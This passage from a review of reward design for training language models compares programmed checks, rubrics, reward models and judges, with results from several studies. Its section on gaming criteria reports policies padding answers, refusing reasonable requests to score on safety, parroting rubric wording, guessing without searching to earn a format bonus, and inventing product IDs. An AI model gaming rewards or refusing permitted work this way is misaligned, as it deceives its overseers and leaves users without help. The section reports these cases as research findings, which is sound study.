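Programmed checks gave the best result on IFEval but made open-ended answers worse. Without a length penalty, the reward model made responses so long that they exceeded the tests' limits, which explains the very low scores.

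Rubrics for the original instructions also failed to improve on SFT. The researchers blame vague requests such as "explain machine learning", which have too many good answers for any list of criteria to cover. Their rewritten versions describe a specific situation whose answer depends on one or two known points. This approach worked best on open-ended prompts, but the researchers were testing their own method and had trouble training the reward model stably. Developers can't rewrite what users will ask, so the gain depends on whether skills learned from definite questions carry over to vague ones. The Arena-Hard scores suggest that these skills do carry over.

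### Gaming written criteria

A policy can meet the wording of a criterion without doing what its author wanted. Shan and Shao describe three forms of this: a policy may pad its answers to seem complete, refuse reasonable requests to score well on safety, or repeat the rubric's own words, for instance by stating that it has ensured safety.

Chang and colleagues saw the first of these at Amazon. When they gave each instruction around ten criteria, some for desirable but optional content, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers that tried to cover as many criteria as possible. They then kept only the mandatory criteria and rewarded a response only if it met them all. Final responses became shorter during training, since extra text could only break a constraint.

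Models can also learn to exploit programmed rewards through shortcuts. When Chang and colleagues trained the same model to search the web, they at first gave a bonus for putting the final answer in the required format. The model learned to earn the bonus by guessing without searching, so they removed the bonus.

Rubrics can also fail by leaving something out. Zhang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant with rubrics written for each query, and 65.0% of its replies met an editorial standard, compared with 38.7% with verifier rewards alone. But the assistant also began to recommend the same product twice and to invent product IDs, which these rubrics didn't cover. Adding general criteria for all queries largely fixed this.

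Rubric scores, like learned rewards, need to be checked with a judge not used in training. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model on AdvancedIF's criteria, and its average score from the training judge rose from 0.756 to 0.795. They chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same prompts, which probably exaggerates the gain. When a different judge scored new responses, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance.

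### Which rewards developers use in 2026

Chang and colleagues describe one full training process in unusual detail. They applied SFT to a 106-billion-parameter base model, then trained it by reinforcement learning in seven stages with different rewards.

| Stage, in order | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and puzzles | A program checks the final answer |
| Programming problems | The code must pass tests |
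| Instruction following | Every criterion must pass, checked by a program or a judge |
| General use of software tools | A program checks the final state of the system |
| Software and terminal tasks | The result must pass tests |
| Web search | A judge compares the answer with a known one |
| Open-ended requests (RLHF) | A reward model with a length penalty |

The researchers put the rewards that are easiest to game late in training, so that the policy has less time to exploit them. Instruction following comes early, even though a judge scores it, because they thought the model was already close to the desired behaviour, which left little to exploit.

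The instruction-following stage used 14,000 single prompts with two to six checkable constraints and 13,000 conversations. In the conversations, another model played a user who added and revised requirements to make the assistant fail. A judge handled criteria such as whether the response avoided recommending shellfish to someone who had mentioned an allergy several turns earlier. This stage raised the IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8% and the score on a test of long conversations from 31.1% to 55.8%. For the 14,000 single prompts, programs checked every criterion, so the reward didn't depend on answer quality. The same set-up lowered quality in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. The AdvancedIF score rose from 45.5% to 62.9%, which makes a severe collapse in quality unlikely, but Chang and colleagues don't report answer quality on the constrained prompts.

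For the last stage, they tried including instruction-following prompts but found that the reward model "could not reliably assess complex constraint satisfaction", so they trained instead on about 76,000 prompts from a public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. This raised Arena-Hard scores from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing, while IFBench scores changed little.

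The finding about the reward model may not apply to others. Amazon used an openly available Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better. Zhang and colleagues found that training with a reward model from the same series raised the share of AdvancedIF criteria met from 82.2% to 84.1%, almost as much as their own method did.

Other developers have published less about their rewards. According to Shan and Shao, DeepSeek reports using rubrics to guide reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-V4, with a reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The developers of GLM-5 list criteria for chat and role-play that include instruction following, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. These accounts show that large developers combine several kinds of reward, but not how much weight each has. Yoon and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among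 the models that tend to satisfy constraints well but give low-quality answers, so combining rewards doesn't guarantee a good balance between the two.

### Replacements for the latent reward, or more estimates of it?

When a user wants only the answer to a sum, a program that checks for the correct number can replace the latent reward entirely. If the user also wants an explanation, the program measures only part of the reward. It measures that part exactly, which no reward model is guaranteed to do, but it can estimate the whole reward less accurately than a reward model. CALIF improves the estimate by adding a likelihood from a language model, which depends on what that model learned about good answers from earlier training on demonstrations and preferences.

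Rubrics cover more of what users want, but they involve more guesses. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) treat every judge, human or machine, as an approximation of an unattainable "oracle" that would give the correct verdict on every criterion. They trained models on medical, legal and financial questions with different judges and had three leading models grade the results. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average within 0.01 of the best available, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6.

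A judge's accuracy on fixed responses only imperfectly predicted how well it would train a policy, as is also true of reward models. On one set of medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with the leading models more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained on its verdicts scored 0.37, while the policy trained on Grok's scored 0.46. A Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts scored lower than it had before training, even though its verdicts had initially agreed fairly well with those of the leading models.

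Even a perfect oracle could determine only whether a response meets the criteria, not which criteria matter to this user or how to weigh them. Researchers also assume in their conclusions that a rubric doesn't fully define quality. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat it as a weakness of rubrics for the original instructions that they didn't improve Arena-Hard scores, which would be irrelevant if the rubric defined quality.

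Rubrics and checks are better understood as further estimates of the latent reward, with errors that are easier to find and correct than those of a learned reward model. Chang and colleagues could read their list of criteria, see that the optional ones encouraged padding, and delete them. A reward model that has learned to score long answers higher can't be corrected this way, and in the final stage of the same project they had to offset length with a separate penalty.
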